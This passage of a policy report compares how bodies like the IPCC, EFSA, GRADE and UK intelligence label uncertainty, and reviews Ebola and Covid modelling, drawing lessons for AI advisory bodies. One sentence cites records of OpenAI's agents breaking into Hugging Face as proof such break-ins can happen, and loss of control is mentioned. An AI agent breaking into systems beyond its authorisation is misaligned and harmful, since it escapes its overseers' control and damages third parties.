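- Publication bias: somebody may have held back unwelcome results.

Assessors can raise a rating if the effect is large, if a bigger dose has a bigger effect, or if every plausible remaining bias would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Much of the evidence on frontier AI, including the Zero Energy test, would lose a level for indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues also suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small, industry-funded studies, and many companies' safety tests fit that description.

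Expert opinion is not a category of evidence in GRADE. The experts have to describe the studies or cases they are interpreting, and assessors rate those. A sentence such as "most panel members believe that AI helps attackers" would therefore get no rating until the members explained why they believe it.

GRADE does not suit every claim about AI. Evidence from a single case report usually rates as very low certainty, which is sensible if the question is how much a drug helps. But one well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. The records of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face establish that such break-ins are possible, so labeling that claim "very low certainty" would mislead people. The GRADE Working Group also discourages modified versions of its system, so an AI body that borrowed only the list of reasons should give its scheme another name.

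### Sources without peer review

The IPCC's procedures (2018) give priority to peer-reviewed work but also allow reports from governments, companies and research institutions, as well as conference papers. Authors who use such sources take on extra responsibility, and the chapter team must review the quality of each one. This is a lot of work for a body whose latest full assessment cited over 66,000 sources of all kinds (IPCC, 2024). The review can also fail, as the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers showed.

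If a source is not publicly available, the author must send a copy to the IPCC's support staff. Reviewers can ask to see it, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case somebody reports an error. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. The IPCC does not accept blogs, social media, broadcasts or privately shared scientific results.

The ban on blogs would be awkward for AI, because companies and independent testers often publish important results as web posts. A company could avoid the ban by calling the same text a report, which suggests that format is a poor test of quality. The rule about copies is much better. A company that wanted an advisory body to use its unpublished results would have to give reviewers a copy, and a figure mentioned on a call would not count. Evidence that METR saw at Anthropic but had to redact would count only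 if reviewers could read it too.

### One claim under five codes

Consider the claim that "AI systems give novices meaningful help towards a serious cyberattack within two years". Nobody can label it yet. Benford and colleagues tell experts to check each word of a question and to replace any that are ambiguous, until some possible study would settle the answer. "Novices", "meaningful" and "serious" all need replacing. It is also unclear whether the claim concerns what AI makes possible or attacks that will actually take place. One version that a study could settle is:

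*In December 2028, people with no security training who can use any public AI system will take over a defended copy of a hospital's network at least 20 percentage points more often than similar people who can use only a search engine.*

Suppose an advisory body has the following evidence, all of it invented:

- A government institute ran a randomised trial in 2026 on a small network with no defences. Of the novices with an AI system, 20 out of 50 took over the network, compared with 5 out of 50 who had only a search engine. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 46.
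- Two AI companies tested their own models on defended networks. One reported a great deal of help and the other almost none, and both gave the body a short report without the data.
- Police have documented six break-ins by untrained people who used AI. None of them closed an essential service.

The members think the claim could turn out false in two ways. There is a 15–25% chance that AI systems will not be capable enough, and a 5–15% chance that safeguards will stop most novices. The chance that at least one of these happens is between 15% and 40% (25% + 15%), so the claim has a 60–85% probability of being true. Benford and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation because it works even if the two outcomes are related. The members' best single estimate is 70%, assuming that no new law restricts the release of models.

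In the table, "meaningful help" stands for the full definition above.

| Code | What the author writes | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | AI systems will give novices meaningful help by December 2028 (limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence). | The authors think the claim is probably true. |
| US | It is likely that AI systems will give novices meaningful help by December 2028. We have low confidence in this judgement, which relies mainly on one trial and assumes no new limits on releasing models. | The best estimate is 70%. |
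| UK | It is likely that AI systems will give novices meaningful help by December 2028. Analytical confidence is low, because there is only one trial and the technology is changing fast. A trial on a defended network would raise it. | The best estimate is 70%. |
| EFSA | There is a 60–85% probability that AI systems will give novices meaningful help by December 2028. This assumes no new limits on releasing models. | There is no overall rating of the evidence. |
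| GRADE | There is low certainty that today's AI systems raise novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points. | There is no forecast for 2028. |

The IPCC's version is the most misleading. One trial on an easy network and two conflicting company reports are limited evidence, so low confidence seems fair, though another team might choose medium. But the authors can't then add "likely", because that would require high confidence. An official would see "low confidence" next to a claim that the authors consider more than twice as likely to be true as false. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so the authors would also have to explain why they published this one, though a possible attack on a hospital surely qualifies.

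The American and British sentences separate the two judgements, and the British one also includes what evidence would help. The EFSA version uses no word for the probability because 60–85% does not match any range on the scale. It gives the most precise figure, but readers must go through the list of uncertainties to learn that the figure depends heavily on one trial.

Under GRADE, the trial's evidence starts at high certainty. It loses one level for indirectness, because the network had no defences, and another for imprecision, because the true difference could be 14 points, which is below the threshold of 20. The resulting rating is low, though a strict assessor might reduce it to very low because of the companies' unpublished data. GRADE rates evidence about an effect and does not forecast how the technology will change, so the rating does not give the probability for 2028.

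An AI advisory body could reasonably give a probability range, as EFSA does, and then add a British-style confidence statement. The two sentences would give the official both the 60–85% range and the warning about the single trial.

### Criticisms of the scales

The most common complaint about the IPCC's two scales is that people confuse them, including the IPCC's own authors. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, found that IPCC authors still used the terms inconsistently. Interviews with these authors traced the inconsistencies to two fundamentally different interpretations of the rules. The wording also differed between the chapters and the much more widely read summaries. Experiments suggest that many readers confuse the scales too.

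The 2010 note was meant to prevent this. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), one aim was to distinguish the different measures more clearly, and Mastrandrea and colleagues state that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability. But officials read the summary, not the note. Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as in the American code, would help more than another warning. EFSA avoids the problem by using one scale, but its readers learn less about the evidence.

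Authors can also get a high confidence rating by making a claim vague. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that "high confidence" means little more than "we think that" when it follows a general statement in an IPCC summary, such as one saying that greater warming makes severe impacts more likely. Similarly, "AI will affect cybersecurity" deserves very high confidence but is useless to a hospital, which could use the claim about 20 percentage points despite its low rating. An author under pressure to sound authoritative will be tempted to delete the number and the date from such a claim.

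Mastrandrea and colleagues anticipated this and told authors not to make findings so general that they lose their meaning. ODNI similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. Both instructions are well meant, but a reviewer cannot easily enforce them. EFSA's word-by-word check is easier to enforce because a reviewer can ask the author what study would settle the question. If the author can't think of one, the claim is too vague to label.

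The third criticism is that numbers make guesses look like measurements. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so "55%" would look too precise. Benford and colleagues reply that experts who find their figures too precise should widen the range, and that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question if there is some relevant evidence.

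EFSA has the better argument here. The yardstick defines "likely" as roughly 55 to 75%, so a British analyst who writes the word is making the same claim as one who writes the numbers, but a reader without the yardstick has to guess the range. A single figure such as 70% is harder to defend, because it doesn't show how unsure the members were. Ranges also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Benford and colleagues accept that this is true of every scientific assessment, but ranges probably miss more for a technology that changes every few months than for a food additive.

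Sometimes experts know too little to give a number. EFSA's rule lets them say so only if they cannot exclude any part of the probability scale. The UN panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control. If its members all thought the chance of one before their next annual report was below 90%, EFSA's rule would have required them to publish that limit, however uninformative it was.

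## What pandemic advisers learned about scenarios and forecasts

Rules for wording are harder to follow under time pressure. During the Ebola and Covid-19 epidemics, modellers had to give governments figures within days or weeks. Most of the figures were carefully labelled, and within months anyone could compare them with the number of people who had fallen ill or died.

### The Ebola estimate of September 2014

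By the end of August 2014, the World Health Organization had counted 3,685 Ebola cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted estimates to help plan the response. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, built a spreadsheet model that followed patients day by day through incubation, illness and recovery. In the model, a patient without effective isolation infected 0.3 people a day, at least ten times as many as a patient in hospital or isolated at home. They projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if trends continued without new interventions or changes in behaviour.

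The better-known figure, 1.4 million, is the same projection multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases. Meltzer and colleagues derived that factor by comparing the number of beds their model implied for 28 August with experts' estimates of the beds in use. More than half of the 1.4 million therefore depended on experts' estimates for a single day.

The epidemic ended with far fewer cases than either CDC figure. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015) reports more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths by November 2015, including those in Guinea, which the CDC projection left out. Critics who compare 28,000 with 1.4 million are comparing reported cases with an estimate of all cases. The fair comparison is with the projection of 550,000 reported cases, which was still almost 20 times too high.

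That would be a very poor result for a forecast. But the projection was conditional. Meltzer and colleagues wrote in the abstract that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments carried out the measures they had promised. They also ran the model with about 70% of patients isolated by late December, and in that run the epidemic had almost ended by 20 January, the same date as the catastrophic projection.

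The January figure is harder to defend than the condition. In discussing their limitations, Meltzer and colleagues suggest that projecting about three months ahead might be more appropriate, but 20 January was almost five months after their last data. They estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Over the 16 weeks from the end of September, doubling every 15 days produces more than three and a half times as many cases as doubling every 20 days.

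The headlines left out the condition. KFF's *CDC Report Estimates Up To 1.4M Ebola Cases By January 2015* (2014) collected the coverage, including a *New York Times* headline that cases could reach 1.4 million in four months. CNN's headline also left out the condition, though the article's first sentence included it. CDC was later careless too, when its *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) called the original Liberian projection "the previous forecast".

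That update gives the best test of the model because it separates the two countries. The model had projected about 226,000 cases in Liberia by 27 December, and the country reported 8,012. Some of the gap was due to the response. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 of the about 16,500 cases that made up the gap on 31 October, and that care in community settings had prevented others. But they used the same model to make these estimates, so the estimates cannot show that the model was right.

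Liberia's weekly cases peaked at about 600 in mid-September, roughly a week before CDC published the 1.4 million figure. Any extra help the figure brought came too late to cause the downturn, though it may have sped it up.

The model's growth rate for Sierra Leone was probably too low. The country reported 9,409 cases by 27 December against a projected 7,600, even though new interventions should have lowered the count. Better reporting may explain the excess, since CDC had cut its correction factor for Sierra Leone from 2.5 to 2.0. Multiplying each figure by the factor CDC used at the time gives 19,000 projected cases and about 18,800 actual ones. But that would mean three months of extra effort had made almost no difference, which is hard to believe.

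CDC regards the estimate as a success. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the agency's role, credits the model with being "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the American and global response. This is the agency's judgement of its own work, and nobody can know how the response would have gone without the estimate. The claim is most convincing for a different result from the same paper, that each 30-day delay in isolating patients would roughly triple the peak. In the model, daily cases peaked at 1,335 with a start on 23 September and at 4,178 with a start a month later. Officials could rely on the tripling more than on either peak figure, because errors that affect both runs partly cancel when the two are compared.

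The January update was more cautious. It looked only 12 weeks ahead and added upper and lower bounds for a 10% change in how many patients were isolated. Its combined baseline for the three countries was about 29,600 reported cases by 20 March 2015, close to the total they had reached by November of that year. The baseline was still too high for March, but no longer by a factor of 20.

### How SAGE's modellers worked

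The UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gave ministers scientific advice on Covid-19. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, consisted of academics from outside government who worked with a secretariat of officials (*A consensus of evidence*, Medley, 2022, written by the subgroup's chair). The subgroup wrote consensus statements with estimates of figures such as the number of new infections and R, the average number of people each infected person infects.

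SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) explains how the subgroup made its six-week projections. Each modelling group ran its own model, fitted to data such as hospital admissions, deaths or antibody surveys. The subgroup combined the results statistically into one projection and reviewed it before SAGE agreed it. One of SPI-M-O's co-chairs told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that members often established their consensus on modelling before SAGE discussed it, so SAGE's agreement may have been a weaker second check than it appears. SPI-M-O provided a better check by including charts that plotted earlier projections against what had happened since.

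The labels on these projections were less clear than the procedure. SPI-M-O called them its "best assessment" of the epidemic's potential path, but also wrote that they were not forecasts or predictions and represented a scenario in which current trends continued. An official could reasonably have been unsure how to read them. The first part of the projection was close to a forecast, because most people who would die within two weeks already had the virus. By week six, the result depended on what ministers and the public did in the meantime. Marking the chart "mostly settled" before week three and "if nothing changes" after it would have been more informative than the disclaimer.

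For longer-term planning, the government used reasonable worst cases. According to *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020), SAGE advised on them, but the Cabinet Office decided which one departments should plan for. In the worst case for autumn 2020, England would have 12,000 to 13,000 infections a day from mid-September to the end of October. On 30 September, SPI-M-O estimated that the true figure was already between 13,000 and 49,000 a day.

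In October, SPI-M-O reported that infections, hospital admissions and deaths had all exceeded the worst-case scenario because it assumed that the government would take decisive action in mid-September to stop the rise. That assumption may have suited a hospital planner, but it made the scenario useless to a minister deciding whether to act. An AI body would make the same mistake if its "worst case" assumed that developers would quickly withdraw a dangerous model.

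### The slides of 31 October 2020

A month later, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, presented the modellers' work on a replacement worst case at the nationally televised press conference where Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. Vallance showed a chart with four curves of daily deaths over the winter, the highest of which passed 4,000 a day. In the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), the chart is labelled "THESE ARE SCENARIOS - NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS".

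SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains where the curves came from. Four academic groups ran their models between 9 and 19 October, so the results were 12 to 22 days old when Vallance presented them. The groups started from an R of 1.3 to 1.5, based on data from late September and early October, and added a seasonal rise of about 10% in transmission. They included no restrictions beyond those of early October, so they left out the local tiers that began on 14 October. SPI-M-O itself summarised the four curves as a peak of about 2,000 deaths a day in December, half the number that people remembered.

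The 4,000 curve came from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge. Three days after the press conference, MPs questioned Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. According to Parliament's transcript, the MP Andrew Griffith pointed out that this curve implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the time Vallance showed it. Whitty put the actual number in the mid-200s. Vallance called the curve an outlier and said that two of the four curves had roughly matched the data so far, while the other two were too high. Someone could have made that comparison before the press conference and either dropped the two high curves or plotted actual deaths beside them.

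Vallance told the MPs that he had presented the curves as a scenario, and that he regretted it if this had not come across. He had a good case that the decision did not depend on them. He said in the hearing, published as the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), that SAGE had a consensus for the next six weeks but none beyond that. On the six-week projection, deaths could match the spring peak by mid-December if nothing changed. The Imperial College modeller Neil Ferguson made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, saying that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days even with the tiers.

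If the six-week projection was enough, the 4,000 curve added alarm but little information. Vallance answered that the public should see what the modellers had produced. Openness is a good reason to publish a working analysis with its assumptions, but a weaker reason to show it for a few seconds before a prime minister announces a lockdown.

Vallance also defended an illustration from September that showed infections rising to about 50,000 a day if they kept doubling. He told the MPs that it was a scenario, not a prediction, and that the numbers had turned out very close. But advisers who take credit when a scenario matches events will find it hard to persuade people to disregard the scenarios that don't.

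The error that the government corrected was on other slides, which showed the six-week projections. Their interquartile ranges, which should contain the middle half of the modelled outcomes, had been miscalculated. AOL's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* (2020) reports that the top of the range for daily admissions on 8 December fell from nearly 9,000 to just over 6,000. For daily deaths it fell from 1,500 to 1,000, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. The government reissued the slides on 3 November, the day before Parliament voted on the lockdown. In a note, it identified the error and said the insights from the analysis were unaffected, but it did not give the old and new figures, so readers had to learn from newspapers that the upper limits had fallen by about a third.

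The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, responded on 5 November. It welcomed the publication of the sources behind the slides but noted that they had appeared three days late (Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020)). It also objected that Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case although the government had not shared its data and assumptions. In a letter to Vallance, Humpherson (2020), in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19*, the regulator's director general, set out what governments should do:

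- publish the data or their sources alongside any press briefing that uses them
- publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time as anyone refers to it in public
- release the underlying data when statistics justify a key decision

The regulator complained that nobody outside government could check the assumptions when they mattered. It did not object to the 4,000 figure itself or to the word "scenario". SPI-M-O's *Preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020), which explains the curves, is dated 31 October, but its web page shows that it came out on 27 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

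### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

A year later, SPI-M-O published scenarios for the new Omicron variant. They projected that deaths in England would peak at between about 600 and 6,000 a day if the government added no restrictions to those already in force. The government added none, and daily deaths never reached the bottom of that range. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* reports that more than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 across the UK from November 2021 to June 2022. That is an average of about 125 a day.

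CDC could defend its Ebola projection by saying that the condition it assumed did not hold. That defence doesn't work for the Omicron projections, because their policy condition was met. Other assumptions were wrong, mainly about severity, since Omicron turned out to be milder than earlier variants.

Graham Medley, the chair of SPI-M-O, gave a different explanation in a Twitter exchange that December. The journalist Fraser Nelson asked why the scenarios did not include a mild variant. Medley replied that such a scenario would not inform a decision, and that the modellers generally modelled what officials asked them to. In other words, the modellers had chosen the scenarios to show ministers when they might need to act, not because these outcomes were the most likely.

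This is sound practice for a hospital manager, who needs to prepare for a surge and loses little if it does not come. The Inquiry's summary supports this caution, noting that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. But a minister considering a lockdown also has to weigh the harm of imposing one unnecessarily. The chance that the variant is mild is the strongest argument for waiting, and leaving out the mild case withheld that argument from ministers.

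Presenting the result as a range made things worse, because most readers would take "600 to 6,000" for a forecast. The modellers could have prevented this misunderstanding by stating next to the range that they had deliberately left out milder outcomes.

### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, tried to make scenario projections testable by asking several modelling teams to work from the same scenarios. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) checked the results of 14 public rounds in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. Many of these researchers had helped to run the Hub or contributed models, so the paper is partly a self-assessment, but it reports plenty of failures.

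Almost every round had the same design. After talking to health officials, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set a low and a high value for each, which made four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then made probabilistic projections of weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. The Hub gave the probability of each outcome within a scenario, but not the probability of the scenario itself.

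The organisers combined the teams' results by averaging probabilities. If one model projects about 1,000 deaths in a week and another about 5,000, the combined distribution keeps both peaks and has a wide interval, so officials can see that the models disagree.

To evaluate a round, Howerton and colleagues first checked whether actual values fell between the low and high values its scenarios assumed. This was true for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They lacked the data to assess assumptions about restrictions such as mask rules. New variants that no scenario had anticipated were a bigger problem. They overturned the assumptions in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The organisers never released one further round because Omicron arrived first.

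They then tested the models only where the assumptions had been roughly right. They discarded every week after an unexpected variant had become dominant and, in the remaining weeks, kept the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the material, in which any errors probably came from the models.

| Rounds | Were the assumptions right? | How did the projections do? |
|---|---|---|
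| 6 and 7, before the Delta wave | Yes, for how easily Delta spreads | Worst of all: they missed the wave's timing and size |
| 11 and 12, the first Omicron wave | Yes, for both spread and severity | Very well over three months |
| 13, after that wave | Yes, for how fast immunity fades | Badly, with large disagreements between models |
| 16, late 2022 | No: vaccine uptake was lower than in any scenario | Well |

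The scenarios used reasonable values for Delta's spread, but the projections still missed the wave. Without the separation, a critic might have blamed the scenarios. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour during a quiet early summer. In Round 16, the projections were good despite a wrong assumption. Across all of Howerton and colleagues' comparisons, the scenario whose assumptions were closest to what happened failed to give the best projection 43% of the time.

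The combined projections were much better than those of single teams, but still overconfident. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across all rounds, the Hub's intervals contained it 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, so they missed about four times as often as they should have. The typical single model's intervals contained it only 40 to 42% of the time. Howerton and colleagues describe the Hub's coverage as "near target levels" in their abstract, but they are referring to periods when the assumptions held.

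The Hub also had trouble with turning points. Its projections correctly identified whether cases, admissions or deaths were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When these were rising, the projections showed an increase only 24% of the time, and those are the weeks when hospitals most need a warning. The projections were clearly more accurate than assuming current levels would continue. They were less accurate than forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those forecasts could use much newer data.

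The Hub was still useful to officials, who used two of its rounds in deciding to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. For that decision, they needed the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters more than an exact count. Howerton and colleagues did not test how accurate those differences were, and nobody can observe them directly, because the country followed only one policy.

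### What the UK Inquiry found

The independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. The report criticised the scientists less than the politicians. The Inquiry's summary concludes that SAGE had provided "high-quality scientific advice at extreme pace", but that the government had limited the usefulness of that advice by not stating clear objectives. Scientists cannot choose useful scenarios if they do not know what ministers want to achieve. The Inquiry also recommended recruiting SAGE's experts openly.

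It did criticise some of the advice from March 2020. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that it found that the containment policy had failed by 12 March, but that experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. They lacked information about the present, which no label on a projection could have supplied.

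The Inquiry then had trouble labelling a result of its own, which it described in four ways. It concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, and estimated how many deaths this would have prevented in England up to 1 July. According to a letter from the statistics regulator, the estimate of a 48% reduction came from Neil Ferguson's evidence and an academic paper, and the Inquiry itself calculated that this was equivalent to 23,000 deaths (Humpherson, 2026).

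| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | "modelling has established" that deaths would have been 48% lower |
| "In Brief" summary | "Modelling shows" that there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths |
| Chair's statement | "the evidence suggests" that deaths would have been 48% lower |
| Main report | it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths |

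The wording is most cautious in the longest text and least cautious in the summary that busy people read. Michael Simmons, economics editor of *The Spectator*, called the Covid Inquiry's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths "total nonsense" and objected that modelling does not establish things (spiked's *‘The Covid inquiry is a waste of time and of £200million’*, 2025). The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston's *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, 2026).

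After the regulator wrote to the Inquiry, Connah (2026) replied on the Inquiry's behalf that "established" had been "too definitive" and did not reflect the uncertainty in all modelling. He said the Inquiry had inadvertently introduced the word while condensing an 800-page report. He added that Hallett had used the model to illustrate a broader finding about timing, which was based on all the evidence.

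The critics were right about the verb, but the estimate is not nonsense. When infections are doubling every few days, a week's delay lets many more people catch the virus. This follows from the growth rate and needs no elaborate model. The size of the effect is much less certain because it depends on how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown. The estimate also stops at 1 July, so it does not show how many of those 23,000 people would have survived the second wave. Nobody can check the estimate against what happened, because the earlier lockdown never took place, so every version should have included the range and the assumptions with the number.

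### How far the comparison holds for AI

Epidemiologists have advantages that AI advisers lack. Their models rest on a mechanism they have studied for a century: infected people infect others, some fall ill after a known delay, and a measurable share of those die. No comparable model connects an AI system's test score to the number of successful cyberattacks a year later. When the Ebola model went wrong, CDC could look for the fault in a few quantities, such as the share of patients in isolation. If an AI projection fails, experts may not agree on which quantities to examine.

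The modellers also received new data every week, which let them correct mistakes quickly. The Hub's projections for Delta improved by round 9, once better information was available. AI advisers have to wait for companies to release models and disclose incidents, and their measures become unreliable over time. METR's time horizon became unreliable within a few years because its tasks became too easy for the systems being tested, whereas a death meant the same thing in 2022 as in 2020.

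SPI-M-O could project deaths two weeks ahead with some confidence because most of the people who would die in that period were already infected. The nearest equivalent in AI is models that companies have trained but not yet released. Their abilities largely determine what the public will be able to use in the following months, so an advisory body that could test them could make short-range forecasts on a similar basis. Without that access, it would lack comparable data, like a pandemic modeller without hospital admissions figures.

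Severe loss of control is even harder to project, because it has never happened and there is no past data to fit a model to. The Hub had up to nine teams, weekly counts and two years of practice, yet outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals about one time in five. An AI body that publishes a 95% interval for 2028 should expect to miss more often than that, and should either widen the interval or not label it 95%.

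## How emergency bodies released early findings and corrected errors

Emergency advisers also have to report what is happening while data are still coming in, then publicly revise their findings when better data arrive. British scientists did this several times with new coronavirus variants. Climate scientists and the World Health Organization (WHO) had to back away from claims they had stated much too firmly. In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official's mistaken reassurance led to a criminal trial.

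### How "too little data" became "no evidence"

On 18 December 2020, NERVTAG, the UK government's advisory committee on new respiratory viruses, discussed the variant that WHO later named Alpha, which was spreading quickly in south-east England. The committee had moderate confidence that Alpha spread substantially more easily than other variants. It concluded that it had too little data to judge whether Alpha also caused worse illness.

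The next day, when announcing new restrictions, the prime minister told the public that there was "no evidence" that the variant caused more severe illness or higher mortality, though he also called the data early and subject to review (Johnson, 2020, *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*). People who die of Covid-19 usually do so weeks after infection, so there could hardly have been much evidence either way in mid-December. His statement was true, but many listeners will have taken it as good news, which they would not have done if he had said "we don't know yet".

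### The finding of January 2021

A month later, with some evidence available, Horby, Huntley and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Note on B.1.1.7 severity*, a NERVTAG paper dated 20 January, that there was a "realistic possibility" that Alpha (B.1.1.7) carried a higher risk of death. A widely used laboratory test happened not to detect one of Alpha's genes, so researchers could pick out probable Alpha cases from ordinary test results and link them to death records.

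The table gives the main analyses behind the finding. A ratio of 1 means Alpha was no deadlier than other variants. The analyses use slightly different types of ratio.

| Analysis | Data | Risk of death relative to other variants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 1.2 million people tested, 2,583 deaths | 1.35 (1.08–1.68) |
| Imperial College London, first method | Tests from across England | 1.36 (1.18–1.56) |
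| Imperial College London, second method | The same tests | 1.29 (1.07–1.54) |
| University of Exeter | Matched cases | 1.91 (1.35–2.71) |
| Public Health England, people with a full 28 days of follow-up | 30,494 people, 51 deaths | 1.00 (0.58–1.73) |
| Public Health England, update of 19 January | 184,414 people, 169 deaths | 1.65 (1.21–2.25) |
| Patients at one hospital trust | 216 patients, 32 of them with Alpha | 0.63 (0.20–1.69) |

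Horby and colleagues disclosed the weaknesses in their evidence. Only about 26% of people who died had taken a community test, and only 30% of those tests showed whether the gene was missing, so the analyses covered about 8% of deaths. They had also found no clear increase in hospital admissions, though they would have expected one if Alpha made people sicker. They noted that Public Health England had earlier found no significant difference, and explained that its analysis included too few deaths to be conclusive.

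The summary refers to "several independent analyses", but "independent" is misleading because the London, Imperial, Exeter and Public Health England teams had all used the same linked records. If those records were unrepresentative, all four teams would have made the same mistake. The full text mentions the shared data, and Paul Hunter, an outside epidemiologist, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to suggestion made in Downing Street press conference* that the groups were working with essentially the same data.

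NERVTAG's *Note on B.1.1.7 severity* (Horby et al., 2021) did not give a range for "realistic possibility" or mention the British government's yardstick, so readers could not tell whether the phrase meant the yardstick's 40 to 50% or was used loosely. The paper's web page has a clearer label, a notice that such documents gave the government rapid evidence during an emergency and have not been peer reviewed. Unlike the UN panel's "advance unedited version", this wording makes clear what kind of checking is missing.

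### How ministers announced it

Johnson announced the finding on 22 January, the same day the committee's paper came out. According to Rev's *Boris Johnson COVID Press Conference Transcript January 22* (2021), he said there was "some evidence" that the variant "may be associated with a higher degree of mortality". That was a fair summary, but he did not mention in the announcement that five weeks earlier he had said there was no such evidence.

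Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, then said that the evidence was not yet strong and explained what it might mean. Of 1,000 men in their sixties who caught the older virus, about 10 would die, and with Alpha the number might be 13 or 14. He was right to give deaths per thousand, because "30% more deadly" sounds alarming to someone who does not know that the starting risk is 1%. But 13 or 14 is a narrow range for figures he called very uncertain. In the analyses that found an increase, the intervals ran from 1.07 to 2.71, which would mean 11 to 27 deaths per 1,000.

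Some of the government's advisers objected. RNZ's *Covid-19* (2021), a BBC report, quotes Graham Medley, a co-author of the paper, as saying that how deadly Alpha was remained an open question and that the finding was not "a game changer". Mike Tildesley, one of the government's modellers, was surprised that Johnson had not waited "a week or two more". The sociologist Robert Dingwall, a member of NERVTAG, told Benn that it was wrong to use the figure to increase public fear, in *30 per cent more lethal claim rests on fragile and uncertain evidence*. Peter Horby, NERVTAG's chair, replied that people would have accused the scientists of a cover-up if they had kept quiet.

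Tildesley had a reasonable case, because no decision depended on the announcement. England was already in lockdown, and Johnson told reporters he did not want to change the measures. Still, a paper that had gone to the government's main scientific committee could easily have leaked, and people would then have heard the 30% figure without the caveats.

### What later studies found

Three weeks later the committee raised its assessment to "likely". In *Update note on B.1.1.7 severity*, Horby, Bell and colleagues (2021) cited the January paper and quoted its promise that more data would follow. They said the assessment had changed because the new analyses used a wider range of sources and allowed for more alternative explanations, whereas the earlier ones had shared the same data and therefore the same possible biases. They also listed results that did not fit, including a Scottish study with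 a ratio for deaths of only 1.08.

The peer-reviewed papers came out in March. *Risk of mortality in patients infected with SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/1* (Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021) compared about 55,000 pairs of people matched by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, place and date of test. There were 227 deaths among those with Alpha and 141 among those without it, a hazard ratio of 1.64 (confidence interval 1.32 to 2.04). The difference appeared only after the first 14 days, which helps explain why the earliest data showed so little. *Increased mortality in community-tested cases of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* (2021) put the increase at 61%, and *Case fatality risk of the SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (2021) put it at 67%.

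In Vallance's example, these figures would mean about 16 deaths per thousand instead of 13 or 14. The cautious announcement had therefore understated the danger. But all three studies relied on community tests in England, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Studies of hospital patients had different results. *Genomic characteristics and clinical effect* found no link between Alpha and severe disease or death among 341 patients. *SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 is associated with greater disease severity among hospitalised women* found no overall increase in deaths among more than 2,000 patients. These results and the earlier ones can both be true if Alpha put more people in hospital but did not make hospital patients more likely to die. Vallance had described the same pattern in January.

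*Increased risk of mortality in patients infected with SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern* (Challen et al., The BMJ, 2021) recounts that the government's modelling group could not agree at first that Alpha was deadlier, because overcrowded hospitals might have explained the extra deaths. The researchers addressed that objection by comparing matched pairs of patients, and they had a first estimate within hours. They acknowledge that their early results could have contained an undetected bias, but they thought an uncertain answer was better than none. The early finding held up, but one success does not show that early findings usually do. The committee would have needed the same caveats if the increase had disappeared in February.

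### Assessments with a separate rating for each property

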